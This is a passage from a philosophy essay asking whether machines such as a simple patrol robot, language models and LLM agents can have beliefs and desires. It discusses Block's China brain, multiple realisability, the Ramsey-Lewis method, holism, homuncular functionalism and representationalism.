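For the same reason, the model it recovers falls short of belief. The model specifies how likely each action is to have each result, but not where the charger is now, which an agent that can see the whole environment has no need to remember. The patrol robot can see only the bay it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments that agents see only in part. Beliefs can also be false, as the register controller's "2" is when the charger is in bay 4, whereas the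 theorem guarantees a model that is close to the truth. Richens and colleagues can recover an agent's own view of the world, including its mistakes, if they assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that view, but this presupposes that the agent has one.

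## Must the inside resemble a human mind or brain?

Anyone who thinks that the right behaviour is not enough for belief has to say what else a system needs. One natural answer is a resemblance to humans, the only believers we are sure of. On this view, a machine that works the way humans do should have beliefs and desires too, and one that works very differently is at best a doubtful case. The machine might have to share only the processes that psychologists describe or, on stricter versions, the organisation of the brain down to single neurons, or even the living material.

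### Roles from the science of the mind

Psychofunctionalism is the least strict of these views. It defines mental states by their causal roles, as described by the science of human psychology rather than by everyday beliefs. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) that if psychologists find that human memory depends on storage mechanisms, list searchers and item comparators, a psychofunctionalist will treat a state's causal relations to all of these as part of what makes it a memory.

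One reason to turn to science is that everyday beliefs about the mind can be wrong or say too little. Wine drinkers recognise the taste of tannin, but few know what causes it or what it leads to, so everyday beliefs may not distinguish it from another equally obscure taste. Everyday beliefs also tie the mind to visible surroundings and bodily movements. Block imagines technicians who take people's brains out for cleaning and keep them connected to their bodies by radio. If an accident destroys someone's body during the cleaning, and the technicians connect the brain to new sense organs but not new limbs, the person would seem to keep almost all their beliefs. A psychofunctionalist can allow for this by treating nerve impulses as the inputs and outputs.

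Psychofunctionally equivalent systems must produce the same outputs and have the same combination of psychological processes between input and output. This requirement applies only down to a certain level of detail, which Block illustrates with a computer that has only two basic instructions. One adds 1 to a register. The other subtracts 1, or jumps to a different instruction if the register contains 0. An engineer can explain how the computer multiplies by showing a program made of these instructions, but she can explain how it adds 1 only by showing a wiring diagram. Psychological explanation may likewise end at certain basic operations, leaving physiologists to explain how neurons carry them out. A silicon machine could then be psychofunctionally equivalent to a human, as long as it built its memories and inferences out of the same basic operations as ours.

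### Liberalism and chauvinism

Block calls a theory of mind liberal if it attributes mental states to things that don't have them, and chauvinist if it denies them to things that do. Functionalists accuse behaviourists of liberalism and identity theorists of chauvinism, but Block argues that functionalists can't avoid both faults themselves. If they define mental states by coarse functional roles, their theory will attribute mental states to systems without minds. Making the roles fine enough to exclude those systems will also exclude minds unlike ours.

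Block illustrates chauvinism with Martians who trade with us and read our journals. He supposes that psychologists from the two planets find that the species differ as if their designers had made opposite choices. One species stores many results and computes little, while the other stores few and computes them as needed. One reasons from a few axioms with many rules, and the other from many axioms with few rules. If belief required human psychology, the Martians would have no beliefs, even if they wrote good journal articles. If the Martians made the same mistake, they would conclude that we have no beliefs.

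Psychofunctionalists could avoid this by taking their roles from a universal psychology that covers every creature with a mind. But then they have to decide which creatures have minds, and if they use behaviourism or commonsense functionalism to do so, they might as well accept that theory instead. Block thinks they could perhaps start with a rough list and revise it as they learn more, as geneticists and linguists did. He accepts that a universal psychology would solve the problem, but says we have no way of knowing whether one is possible.

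The same difficulty arises for inputs and outputs. If outputs have to be movements of arms and legs, a creature that communicates by magnetic fields has no mind, and if they have to be nerve impulses, no machine has one. But if anything can be an input or an output, a rich enough sheik could give the economy of Bolivia a mind by manipulating it until its credits, debits and growth rates were related to one another as his own mental states are. Block thinks it is as certain as anything in this debate that the Bolivian economy could not have a mind.

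Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson offer a reasonable reply on behalf of functionalists who don't specify the kind of device. They require the inputs and outputs to have a natural connection to the surroundings that the mental states are about. The magnetic creature and the patrol robot are connected to their surroundings in this way, but the Bolivian economy has no such connection to whatever the sheik is thinking about. The condition is vague and may still count too many systems as having mental states. Block himself says his argument is not conclusive and only puts the burden of proof on functionalists.

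### The people of China

Block's best-known example of liberalism uses the machine tables from early functionalism, and a small version is easiest to follow. The register controller can be written as a table of only 500 rows, so 500 people could run the robot. A board shows one of 25 letters, one for each combination of charger and target, and each person is responsible for one pairing of a letter with a signal. When that pairing comes up, the person sends the robot its move and changes the letter on the board, without needing to know anything about robots.

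In Block's version, the machine table describes a human being, and a billion people in China carry it out by radio for an hour. Satellites display the current state, and an artificial body supplies the inputs and carries out the movements. An hour is long enough, because a system's organisation at a given time depends on what it would do then with any input, not only on what it actually does. The system has the same machine table as you, but it seems doubtful that it has a mind, and especially that it feels anything.

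If your behaviour can depend on thirty unrelated yes-or-no beliefs, the table needs 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion, and each state needs a row for every input, so a billion people would not be nearly enough. Block can accept this, since he says his argument only needs the case to be possible in principle. A bigger problem, which Godfrey-Smith points out in *Reduction in Real Life*, is that the system, like anything described by a machine table, has only one state at a time, so its beliefs and desires can't be separate states that combine to produce actions. In the example with 500 people, nothing on the board stands for the charger's location alone, and five different letters go with the charger being in bay 2. Some functionalists would accept "showing one of those five letters" as a state in its own right. Others could deny that this system has beliefs and desires without requiring it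 to resemble a human.

*Four Challenges to Functionalism* describes a version that avoids this problem. Each person imitates a single neuron by dialling certain phone numbers when certain others ring in, so the system has whatever separate states the brain has. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson admit that this could never happen, because there are too few people, they would be too slow and would get bored, and nobody will ever write a program at the level of neurons, which Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson consider absurdly fine-grained. The system has all the roles that commonsense functionalists think crucial and nearly every other functional feature of a human, which is far more than they require. If it has no beliefs, then almost every kind of functionalism is false, including the fine-grained kinds.

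Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think the system does have beliefs, and that we find this hard to accept because it is so large. An intelligent creature the size of a microbe, travelling through a human brain, would see only widely spaced objects sending each other simple signals, and might insist that nothing there could think. In a note, Block concedes that intuition is much less clear about this version, since the system would share our psychological mechanisms. He also doesn't object to the mere presence of little people inside a system. He thinks you would go on thinking and feeling as before if the particles in your body were gradually replaced by tiny spaceships whose crews imitated electrons and protons.

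Block's doubts are also mainly about conscious experience. Two people might have the same functional organisation even though red things look to one the way green things look to the other. But it is hard to see how they could if one believed P and denied Q while the other believed Q and denied P. Block also says that if little people carried out the operations of human psychology, and one of them put a sentence into storage, we might have reason to say that the system remembers the sentence's content. So even Block, who invented the China brain, thinks that some systems of this kind have beliefs.

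### Comparing minds and brains at the same grain

The neuron-by-neuron version suggests at most that copying the brain's organisation is enough for belief, but doesn't show that it is necessary. Functionalists usually argue that the brain's details are not required because different physical states can realise the same mental state, but some philosophers think this claim seems plausible because of an unfair comparison.

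In *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that multiple realisability looks obvious only because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Saying that a woman and her cat both want water ignores all the differences between their desires. Described cell by cell, their brains differ, but so do two women's brains, and even one woman's brain on Monday and on Tuesday. There is much more agreement at the level of detail neuroscientists use. They map the brain largely by psychological measures, and they compare species as they do so. Bechtel and Mundale conclude that, at least among living organisms, we are unlikely to find many cases of the same mental state with different kinds of brain state.

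It is not enough for a functionalist to point out that the parts differ, and Block warned against arguing this way. Wooden and metal objects differ in their microscopic structure, but they can have the same temperature because the average energy of their molecules can be the same. The functionalist has to make the stronger claim that no interesting physical property is shared by all the realisers of a mental state and by nothing else.

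Functionalists can also question the evidence. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that homologous brain structures are a poor test because species inherited them from a common ancestor, so it is no surprise that they work alike. Structures that evolved separately for the same job would be a better test. Carrie Figdor notes that philosophers commonly use "multiple realizability" for possible as well as actual cases. Someone who asks whether a computer could have beliefs needs only a possible case, and comparisons of monkeys and cats can't rule one out.

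Describing mental states and brain states at the same level of detail also gives little support to a strict structural test. Bechtel and Mundale say that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do. If a category of brain state is coarse enough to cover humans and cats, and depends on what the state does, then a silicon state might belong to it too. Their argument counts more against generous attributions of belief. Humans who believe that a charger is in bay 2 can mention it, doubt it, or infer that someone moved it, while the register controller can only drive there. The two states look the same only if we describe both very coarsely.

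### Living material

One reason for thinking that biology matters concerns experience. Block tentatively suggests that what our experiences are like may depend on the physical and chemical nature of our information processing, and not just on the flow of information. Mindscape, a podcast that interviewed him, describes him as a long-standing defender of the view that consciousness involves more than functional inputs and outputs. On this view, a computer might do everything a brain does and still feel nothing, because the wrong kind of physical system carries out its functions.

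The philosopher Rosa Cao, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), argues instead that a computer might be unable to do everything a brain does. Nobody can make a working saw out of butter, because what a saw does limits what it can be made of. Early functionalists could think of the brain as a network of cells that either fire or don't, and many materials could do that. But neuroscientists have since found that many other kinds of brain activity are crucial, including chemical signalling, the work of cells other than neurons, and the brain's constant changes to itself. Putnam bet that different creatures could share psychological states that were physically realised in different ways, and Cao concludes that this bet was much less safe than he supposed. If engineers built a silicon part that did everything a neuron does, she would have to give up her objection to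 that part, but Block could keep his.

Block's suggestion and the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view are only about consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth asks whether AI systems can be conscious as well as intelligent, treating these as separate questions. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel mentions both, along with Godfrey-Smith, as holding biological views of consciousness. Cao's argument is about mental states in general, so it could apply to belief and desire.

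Whether belief requires a brain depends on how much of what the brain does is part of the role of belief. If the role includes everything that neurons and their chemistry contribute, perhaps only brains can fill it. But if a belief only has to respond to evidence, combine with other beliefs and guide action according to the believer's desires, far more materials might be able to fill the role. Cao shows that a function, once specified, limits the possible materials, but we can't use this to decide which function to specify.

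Doubts about consciousness might lead to doubts about some beliefs. Suppose a perfect functional copy of someone with a headache has no experiences. Block thinks the copy would still believe, mistakenly, that it has a headache. Someone who holds that nobody can be wrong about being in pain would have to say that the copy lacks this belief, and so that the right functional organisation is not enough even for belief. But this problem affects only beliefs about one's own experiences, and most beliefs, such as those about battery chargers, are about other things.

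### Scoring a language model against people

Even a structural standard has to leave out some features of the human mind or brain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* makes this point with a joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best material model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one, so it proposes a way to choose which human features to require. The paper applies this method to Centaur. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices made by people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts such choices so well that Binz and colleagues consider it a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition.

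One of the experiments is a game called the two-step task. A player chooses between two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player chooses between two aliens. Each alien sometimes gives treasure, and how often it does so changes slowly. A player who just repeats what worked will take the same rocket again after finding treasure, while one who keeps track of where the rockets go will switch if the treasure was on the planet that this rocket rarely visits. People's choices show a mixture of both strategies.

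From theories of how people do this, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* derives four structural requirements, with weights that add up to 1:

- The system updates the values that guide its choices after each outcome (1/3).
- It evaluates a rocket by combining the chances of reaching each planet with what it expects to find there (1/3).
- It keeps the relevant information in memory between choice and outcome (1/6).
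- Its memory holds only about three or four items, which fade if not refreshed (1/6).

Centaur meets only the requirement to keep information in memory. Its weights stay fixed during the game, it has no explicit mechanism for working out a rocket's value, and it can take in a whole session of text without forgetting any of it. The overall score for plausibility as a model of human cognition is

P = ½S + ¼G + ¼M.

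S is almost exactly the weighted share of structural requirements that the system meets, G measures its range of abilities, and M measures how closely its performance matches people's. Centaur has S = 0.17, G = 0.37 and M = 0.96, so P = 0.42. A system that matched people perfectly and had every ability on the list, but met none of the structural requirements, would have a P of only about 0.5.

These requirements can exclude a system for reasons that have no obvious bearing on belief. If someone restricted Centaur's memory to four fading items, and its performance stayed the same, its score would rise from 0.42 to about 0.50. This might make it a better model of people, but hardly a better candidate for having beliefs. A Martian with a perfect memory would lose marks too. The requirement to combine the rockets' chances with what the planets offer is more relevant, because it concerns how information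 about the world guides a choice. But the paper says Centaur doesn't meet it because the model has no explicit mechanism for combining them, and doesn't examine the model's internal activity for a less obvious mechanism. As with the patrol robot's network controller, the information might be there in a form that nobody has looked for.

To test whether Centaur's success is special, the paper also compares it with five general-purpose language models that had no training on the psychology experiments but could look up a sample of the game's rewards. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a person's actual choice, so lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.693. Centaur scored 0.51, the best of the other models about 0.54, and a standard psychological model of the task 0.61. The comparison is rough because the five models' probabilities are estimated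 from repeated answers. When the researchers withheld information about the current round's reward, the two models they retested did little better than a coin toss. These results are a good reason not to infer human-like processes from a close match to human choices, but they don't show that any of the models lacks such processes.

A further comparison, with brain scans, provides weaker evidence. Binz and colleagues had used Centaur's internal activity to predict activity in people's brains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports that other language models, when asked to write activity levels for 14 brain regions, produced patterns that had an average correlation of up to 0.93 with the real ones. But the instructions included an example pattern, which the paper acknowledges the models may have partly copied. What a model writes about brains is also poor evidence about what happens inside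 the model. The result does show that a high correlation with brain activity can be easy to get, so correlation alone is a weak test of whether a model's structure resembles a brain's.

The scoring system is mainly meant to test whether a model can help explain human thinking. Centaur could fail that test and still have beliefs, as Block's Martians would. The paper's conclusion suggests a looser requirement, a "minimal cognitive core" that apes may share with us. A system with this core combines perceptual information, moves between internal states in ways that follow inferences and respond to feedback and context, and chooses actions that affect what it perceives next. The register controller has simple versions of most of this. Its signals carry information about the bay, the battery and the charger, an empty bay makes it change its registers, and each move affects the next signal. It is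 much less clear whether changing a 2 to a 3 because bay 2 is empty counts as an inference.

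## How does a mid-level account choose the roles that matter?

Whether the register controller makes an inference when it changes a 2 to a 3 depends on what role an inference has to play, and the same is true of belief and desire. Someone who thinks that the right behaviour isn't enough, but that a human psychology isn't necessary, has to specify which internal roles are required. Functionalists usually do this with Lewis's method of defining mental states by their roles in a theory, so most of their disagreement is about which theory to use.

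### A detective story without names

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a murder mystery. A detective tells a group of listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names, so they know only what they learn about X, Y and Z from the story. The detective could have begun "There are three people such that..." instead. That version, with variables in place of names, is the story's Ramsey sentence. If it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum. This identification follows from the way the detective introduced the name, and the listeners do not adopt it to keep their theory simple.

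Lewis thinks that words like "belief" work as if someone had introduced them in a story of this kind. We first collect the platitudes about mental states, the things everyone knows about them and knows that everyone else knows. Most have the same form: someone in a certain combination of mental states who receives a certain stimulus tends to go into certain other mental states and act in a certain way. We then join the platitudes into one sentence and form its Ramsey sentence. Belief is the state that fills the position from which we removed the word "belief".

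Nobody ever introduced the word this way. Lewis calls the story a myth, but a good one if our words mean what they would mean if the story were true. He says he has not tested this. His one piece of evidence is that the platitudes sound true by definition, which would explain why so many philosophers found behaviourism plausible.

### Three clauses for the patrol robot

A very small theory of the patrol robot shows how this works:

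1. When the robot sees the charger in bay *n*, it comes to believe that the charger is in bay *n*, and it goes on believing this until it sees otherwise.
2. When the battery is low and the robot believes that the charger is in bay *n*, it comes to want to be in bay *n*.
3. When the robot wants to be in bay *n*, it moves towards bay *n*, or stays if it is already there.

Since *n* can be any of the five bays, these three clauses replace fifteen separate ones. Lewis deals with the enormous number of possible beliefs in the same way, by treating belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers.

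Now replace "believes that the charger is in bay *n*" with x(n), and "wants to be in bay *n*" with y(n). Let S(n) stand for seeing the charger in bay *n*, L for a low battery, M(n) for moving towards bay *n* or staying there, and → for "causes". The theory becomes:

T(x, y) = for every n: [S(n) → x(n), until the robot sees otherwise] and [L and x(n) → y(n)] and [y(n) → M(n)].

Its Ramsey sentence is ∃x ∃y T(x, y), and the definitions are:

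The robot believes that the charger is in bay *n* if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) and the robot has x(n)].

The robot wants to be in bay *n* if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) and the robot has y(n)].

In the register controller, let x(n) be the state in which the charger register holds *n*, and y(n) the state in which the target register holds *n*. All three clauses are then true, but they would not be if we swapped the registers. Suppose the robot passes the charger in bay 2 with a full battery on its way to bay 5. The charger register changes to 2 but the target register stays at 5, so the first clause is false of the target register. The two registers can hold the same number for a long time, when only their causes and effects show which one is the belief.

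The definition would fail without the end of its first clause. A passing sensor signal that the charger is in bay 2 also comes from seeing it there and, if the battery is low, also leads to a target of 2. The signal and the register would then fit the definition of the belief equally well, and Lewis says that a term with two equally good candidates names nothing, like "the moon of Mars". But the signal is gone a second later, while the register keeps its number, so only the register satisfies the full clause.

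For a realiser functionalist like Lewis, the robot's belief that the charger is in bay 2 is therefore the state of its charger register when it holds 2. A role functionalist would say the belief is the property of having some state that plays the same role. Neither would accept three clauses as a serious theory of belief, just as Block doesn't accept his pin-prick theory as a serious theory of pain.

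### Why the method does not choose a level

We could have started with a shorter theory: if the robot has seen the charger in bay *n* and has not since seen otherwise, then it moves towards bay *n* when its battery is low. This theory contains no mental terms to replace, so it amounts to a behavioural test, and all three controllers pass it. Robert Stalnaker's definitions, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes, require only a little more. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. These definitions link belief to desire only through action. *AI Wellbeing* says that, on such a theory, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs.

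We could also have started with a longer theory. For example, we could add a fourth clause saying that when the robot doesn't find the charger where it expected, it comes to expect it in the next bay. This is true of the register controller, but adding it would mean that a robot that searches the bays in the opposite order has no beliefs about the charger. If we add the steps by which the processor copies one register into another, we may exclude a machine that runs the same program on relays. The method will turn any of these theories into definitions, but it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

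Much also depends on what we mean by "state" and "causes". The table controller stores only a record of past signals. But we can sort all possible records into five groups by the number the register controller would have in its charger register after the same signals. We can also sort them into five groups by the number it would have in its target register. Let x(n) be the state a record is in when it belongs to group *n* of the first sorting, and y(n) the state it is in when it belongs to group *n* of the second. When the robot sees the charger in bay 2, the record enters x(2) and stays there until the robot sees otherwise. Whenever the battery is low, a record in x(2) is also in y(2), and the robot heads for bay 2.

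If → only means that the second thing happens whenever the first does, then the table controller satisfies all three clauses. If it means that one state brings about another, the second clause is false, because x(2) and y(2) are just two ways of sorting the same record. Block points out in a note that machine tables need only the weaker relation. A system fits a machine table as long as the right conditionals are true of it, even if something outside the system makes them true. A functionalist who wants to exclude lookup tables therefore has to insist on causation, and probably also on some limit to which groupings count as states. (Any claim that a physical system carries out a particular computation needs a limit of this kind.)

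In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Block objects more broadly to the kind of programme that Lewis began. He argues that it neglects the facts in virtue of which something has a mind, and that any account it does give of them is trivial in one version and implausible in another.

### Holism and "near enough"

Because the method defines belief and desire together, a difference in one can affect the other. Suppose we add a patrolling clause, which says that a robot wants to be at the far end of the corridor when its battery is full and it has reached its target. A robot that stays where it is until its battery runs low does not satisfy the new theory, so it has neither the desire to patrol nor any belief about the charger, even if its charger register works perfectly.

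This is the problem of holism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a difficulty for every version of functionalism. If we define pain partly by the sophisticated beliefs it causes, then animals without those beliefs cannot share our pains, and people who cannot feel pain may not share our beliefs. Two people who reason differently because of culture or temperament might have no mental states in common.

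Lewis gives an example of how severe this could be. Suppose one platitude is that people believe they are in pain only when they are, and that this platitude is so important that nothing can violate it and have a mind. Someone who had the state that is normally the belief that one is in pain, without being in pain, would then have no mental states at all. Lewis neither endorses nor rejects these suppositions.

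His reply to the general problem is that a system only has to come near enough. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody, but the listeners can still work out who Y is. The names belong to whichever people come nearest to making the story true, as long as they come near enough and no one else comes equally near. Lewis also weakens the theory itself, so that it requires most of the platitudes to be true and not all of them. If "most" means at least two out of three, the theory of the robot becomes:

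(1 and 2) or (1 and 3) or (2 and 3).

Counting clauses doesn't work well for broken robots. If a robot's wheels have seized, only the first two clauses are true, but we would naturally say that it still believes the charger is in bay 2 and wants to get there. Another robot's charger register has been stuck at 1 since it left the factory, so it goes to bay 1 whenever its battery is low, whatever it has seen. The last two clauses are true of this robot, but it hardly seems to believe anything about the charger. Both robots satisfy two of the three clauses, so some clauses must matter more than others.

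A second reply defines each mental state by only the part of the theory most relevant to it. The lazy robot would then keep its beliefs, since patrolling has little to do with them. This is sensible, but the relevant part is hard to identify. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, commonsense functionalists would have to separate what belongs to the concept of belief from what merely happens to be true of beliefs, and many philosophers since W. V. Quine have doubted that anyone can draw this line. The notion of "near enough" is no more precise, and Lewis himself says that it is easy to understand but hard to analyse.

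Holism also arises in accounts of what a belief is about. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, describes Lewis as holding that the correct interpretation of someone's whole theory of the world is, roughly, the one that comes closest to making it true. Such an interpretation fits all of a person's beliefs at once, so changing some could alter what the others are about. Stalnaker distinguishes several senses in which Lewis might be committed to holism about content.

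### Thoughts that depend on earlier thoughts

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, also start from platitudes, but emphasise the platitude that later thoughts depend on the content of earlier ones, which excludes Blockhead. They point out that believing the earth is flat is irrational only given everything else you believe and what has happened to you, so we already judge beliefs partly by how they came about.

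Things that don't think can also depend on their earlier states. A sundial's state on Monday is a major cause of its ability to tell the time on Tuesday. A person's responses on Tuesday depend on their state on Monday too, but also on what has happened and what they have thought about in the meantime.

Commonsense functionalists ignore what a system is made of and how its neurons or circuits work, as long as it has the everyday roles and a natural connection to its surroundings. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson illustrate this view with a version of John Searle's Chinese room. Tex, who understands only English, sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a book's instructions for matching characters. They agree with Searle that Tex doesn't understand Chinese, and they think Tex and the book together don't understand it either, because this combined system responds only to words,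 not to what they stand for. It can respond to the Chinese word for "book", for example, but not to a book.

Next they connect the room by radio to a robot with eyes, ears and limbs, and suppose that the book is detailed enough to be a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman. They think there is now someone who understands Chinese, and they call her Lin. She consists of the robot, the radio, the book and parts of Tex's brain. When the robot enters Kowloon, Lin may believe that she is entering Kowloon, although Tex, in Dallas, has never heard of the place. They compare this to a Macintosh that runs Windows by imitating an Intel chip. The Macintosh operating system can list the menus in its own windows, but not those inside the window running Windows. A system can therefore have different beliefs from the system that runs it.

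This account handles Block's dilemma between liberalism and chauvinism fairly well, since it excludes Blockhead and the Bolivian economy but includes Block's Martians. Some people will find it too liberal because it also includes Lin and the China brain. The register controller satisfies the dependence requirement, since the number in its charger register depends on the number there a second ago and on what the robot has just seen. But sundials also depend on their earlier states, so the other platitudes must mostly determine which systems have beliefs and goals.

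In *Get the Latest Upgrade*, Maley and Piccinini doubt that platitudes can determine which roles matter. Among the problems they list for the first version of functionalism are whether there is a suitable body of platitudes, whether it would amount to a theory, and whether it would be precise enough to pick out anyone's actual mental states. Few people could state the dependence requirement without help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that common sense may include what people would recognise after some Socratic questioning, which could involve describing Blockhead to them. But Pelczar has considered Blockhead carefully and still thinks it has a mind. If enough people agreed with him, commonsense functionalists would have no grounds for the requirement.

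### Dividing a capacity among simpler parts

Other functionalists look at how a system divides up its work. A traditional worry about explaining the mind by inner representations is that something has to interpret them. If that takes a little person in the head, or homunculus, we then have to explain how the homunculus does it. The homuncular functionalists Daniel Dennett and William Lycan accept homunculi but make them less and less clever. They explain a capacity by a team of subsystems, each with a simpler job than the whole, and then explain each subsystem the same way, until the jobs are simple enough for a mechanism to do.

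*An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) describes Lycan's invented face recogniser. A viewpoint locator works out whether a face is seen from the left, the right or the front. An analyser then encodes its features, a librarian compares the code with those in memory, and a public relations officer has the matching name spoken aloud. The analyser consists of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which records each square as a 0 or a 1. The scanner contains a light meter, which uses chemicals that react to light.

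A homuncular functionalist considers how the parts of a system divide the labour, including what each contributes to the whole, and ignores what they are made of. How a part does its job matters only at the next level down. Lycan adds that these jobs are purposes established by natural selection, although he thinks talk of purposes is more natural at the top of the hierarchy than at the bottom. Closer to Truth's *Lycan's Homuncular Functionalism* quotes a review in which Thomas Polger and Owen Flanagan say that the homuncular part of Lycan's view is so widely accepted that it no longer distinguishes his functionalism from others.

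The register controller has one part that keeps track of the charger, another that sets the target and a third that steers. The table controller also consists of very simple parts, one that adds signals to the record and one that looks for the matching row. Neither part has the job of keeping track of the charger. A homuncular functionalist can therefore say that the table controller lacks a belief about the charger, but only by requiring parts that do particular jobs, rather than just simple parts.

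Language agents raise a different problem. *AI Wellbeing* describes agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent's program writes the agent's observations into a memory file in English, picks out the important ones and has a language model write a plan for the day. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked them what they would like to do there. We can explain this behavior by dividing the agent into an observer, a memory and a planner. But the planner is a language model that can already reason and converse, so it is hardly simpler than the agent, and we would still have to explain the model in terms of its own parts.

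The homuncular strategy escapes Block's dilemma only if we specify how deeply a system's division of labour must match ours. Requiring a match only at the first step is rather liberal, because anything with a tracker, a target-setter and a steerer may then have beliefs. Yet even that requirement might exclude Block's Martians, if they use an enormous memory to do what we do by calculation. Requiring a match at every step, down to the chemicals, is chauvinist, because it excludes a face recogniser with a camera chip.

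Requiring purposes helps with the objection that functionalism is too liberal. Neither a designer nor natural selection gave the credits and debits of Bolivia's economy the purpose of tracking what the sheik is thinking about. But if belief requires purposes, an exact copy of the register controller that came together by accident has no beliefs, although it works just as well. And if purposes come only from natural selection, no computer has a purpose. Maley and Piccinini note that functionalists need not define purposes by evolution, so perhaps a designer's intentions or a network's training could supply them.

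### Is there a single middle level?

Johnson explains that Lycan thinks anything in nature can be described by its purpose or by its parts, and that each part can be described in both ways too. The scanner is part of the analyser's structure, but it also has its own function, encoding squares, and its own structure, which includes a light meter. "Function" and "structure" therefore apply at every level, and which word we use for a thing depends on the level from which we describe it.

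A test for beliefs and goals that requires a computer to match a brain neuron by neuron still requires functional roles, only in much finer detail. Unless the test also requires a particular material, it differs from a mid-level account only in degree. This weakens the idea that there is one functional level, with behaviour above it and structure below.

Even if "function" and "structure" are relative, belief can have a critical level, the one best suited to attributing it. The second floor of a house is upstairs from the first and downstairs from the third, but the bathroom is still on the second floor. For the three-clause theory, the critical level is where we describe what the two registers hold. If we describe only the robot's moves, we leave out the states that the clauses are about, and if we describe the transistors, we add detail that the clauses don't need. Lycan places psychological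 capacities just below the whole organism and several levels above neurobiology, and he thinks it implausible to locate them directly at the level of neuroanatomy. Other mental states might have different critical levels, so there might be several middle levels.

Johnson objects that Lycan combines two kinds of hierarchy. In one, smaller things make up larger ones, as atoms make up molecules and molecules make up cells. In the other, the levels are different descriptions of the same thing, such as "a stretch of DNA", "a gene" and "a carrier of hereditary information". Johnson thinks psychological capacities are related to the activity of neurons in the second way. The same seems true of the patrol robot. If the robot has a belief about the charger, "the register holds 2" is another description of the state that plays the belief's role, not a description of a small part of the belief. The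 register's individual memory cells are smaller parts, and none of them plays that role alone.

Homuncular explanations also have to end somewhere, and Dennett's were supposed to end at a "dumb" bottom level that can be explained mechanically. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The discontinuity of levels in cognitive science*, argue that he made this harder for himself when he later came to think that even neurons may need to be described as if they had aims. This is a problem for explaining brains, but not conventional computers, because engineers already know that the transistors only switch.

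### Representations that do something

Jerry Fodor and other representationalists add a requirement, because they think that believing something means having an inner representation of it that helps cause further thoughts and actions. *AI Wellbeing* cites Schwitzgebel's estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of this view. Representationalists consider a system's representations and what these cause, but ignore the material that carries them. The same sentence, for example, can be written in ink or stored in a computer's memory.

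Fodor also thought that these representations form a language of thought. Maley and Piccinini give the usual reasons. People can think indefinitely many thoughts, and anyone who can think that Sheldon chased Leonard can also think that Leonard chased Sheldon. Both facts would be easy to explain if thoughts, like sentences, had parts that could be rearranged.

Representationalism and the Ramsey-Lewis method can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. In the earlier example, 500 people run the patrol robot by changing the letter on a board. If "showing one of the five letters for a charger in bay 2" counts as a state, the board satisfies the three clauses about as well as the registers do. But each letter stands for the charger's location and the target together, so a strict representationalist would say that only the registers can hold beliefs.

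This probably shouldn't matter so much. If we replaced each letter with a pair of digits, such as "2, 5", there would be a separate symbol for the charger's location, but the 500 people could still treat each pair as a single sign and do exactly what they did before. A representationalist can reply that the system has to use the symbol separately, as the register controller does when it copies one number and leaves the other alone. That is a better requirement, but it concerns how the system processes its symbols, and changing the notation would not satisfy it.

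The agents in Smallville seem to meet the requirement easily. According to *AI Wellbeing*, the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file, and the program gives the sentence its role by specifying how the language model uses it. Neural networks are harder to judge. Connectionists, who model the mind as a neural network, take a mental representation to be a pattern of activity across many units. Maley and Piccinini report that defenders of the language of thought doubted that networks could explain how thoughts recombine, while connectionists replied that their models were more like brains. If the connectionists are right about brains, a strict version of Fodor's requirement could imply that humans have no beliefs. Most of us would rather give up the requirement, which suggests we are more certain of the everyday role of belief than of any theory about its format.

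A looser requirement has the opposite fault of counting too many things as beliefs. The reading on a car's fuel gauge represents how much fuel is left, and a low reading can switch on a warning light. If any representation that causes something were a belief, the gauge would believe that the tank was nearly empty. To exclude it, representationalists need further clauses about how beliefs combine with desires, like the one that sends the patrol robot to its charger only when its battery is low.

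## When does a computer really have the organisation ascribed to it?

Even if everyone agreed on the clauses that define belief and desire, we would still have to find out whether a given machine satisfies them. Even the table controller satisfied the small theory of the patrol robot, on a weak reading of "causes", once we had grouped its records suitably. If we may group states however we like, a functional description might be true of almost anything and so tell us very little. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that functionalists face this problem.

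### The brick as a traffic light

Putnam claimed that every ordinary object realises every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is a machine table with a limited number of states, and one without inputs goes from each state to the next. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* and accepts its main physical premise, that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because changing radiation from its surroundings keeps reaching it.

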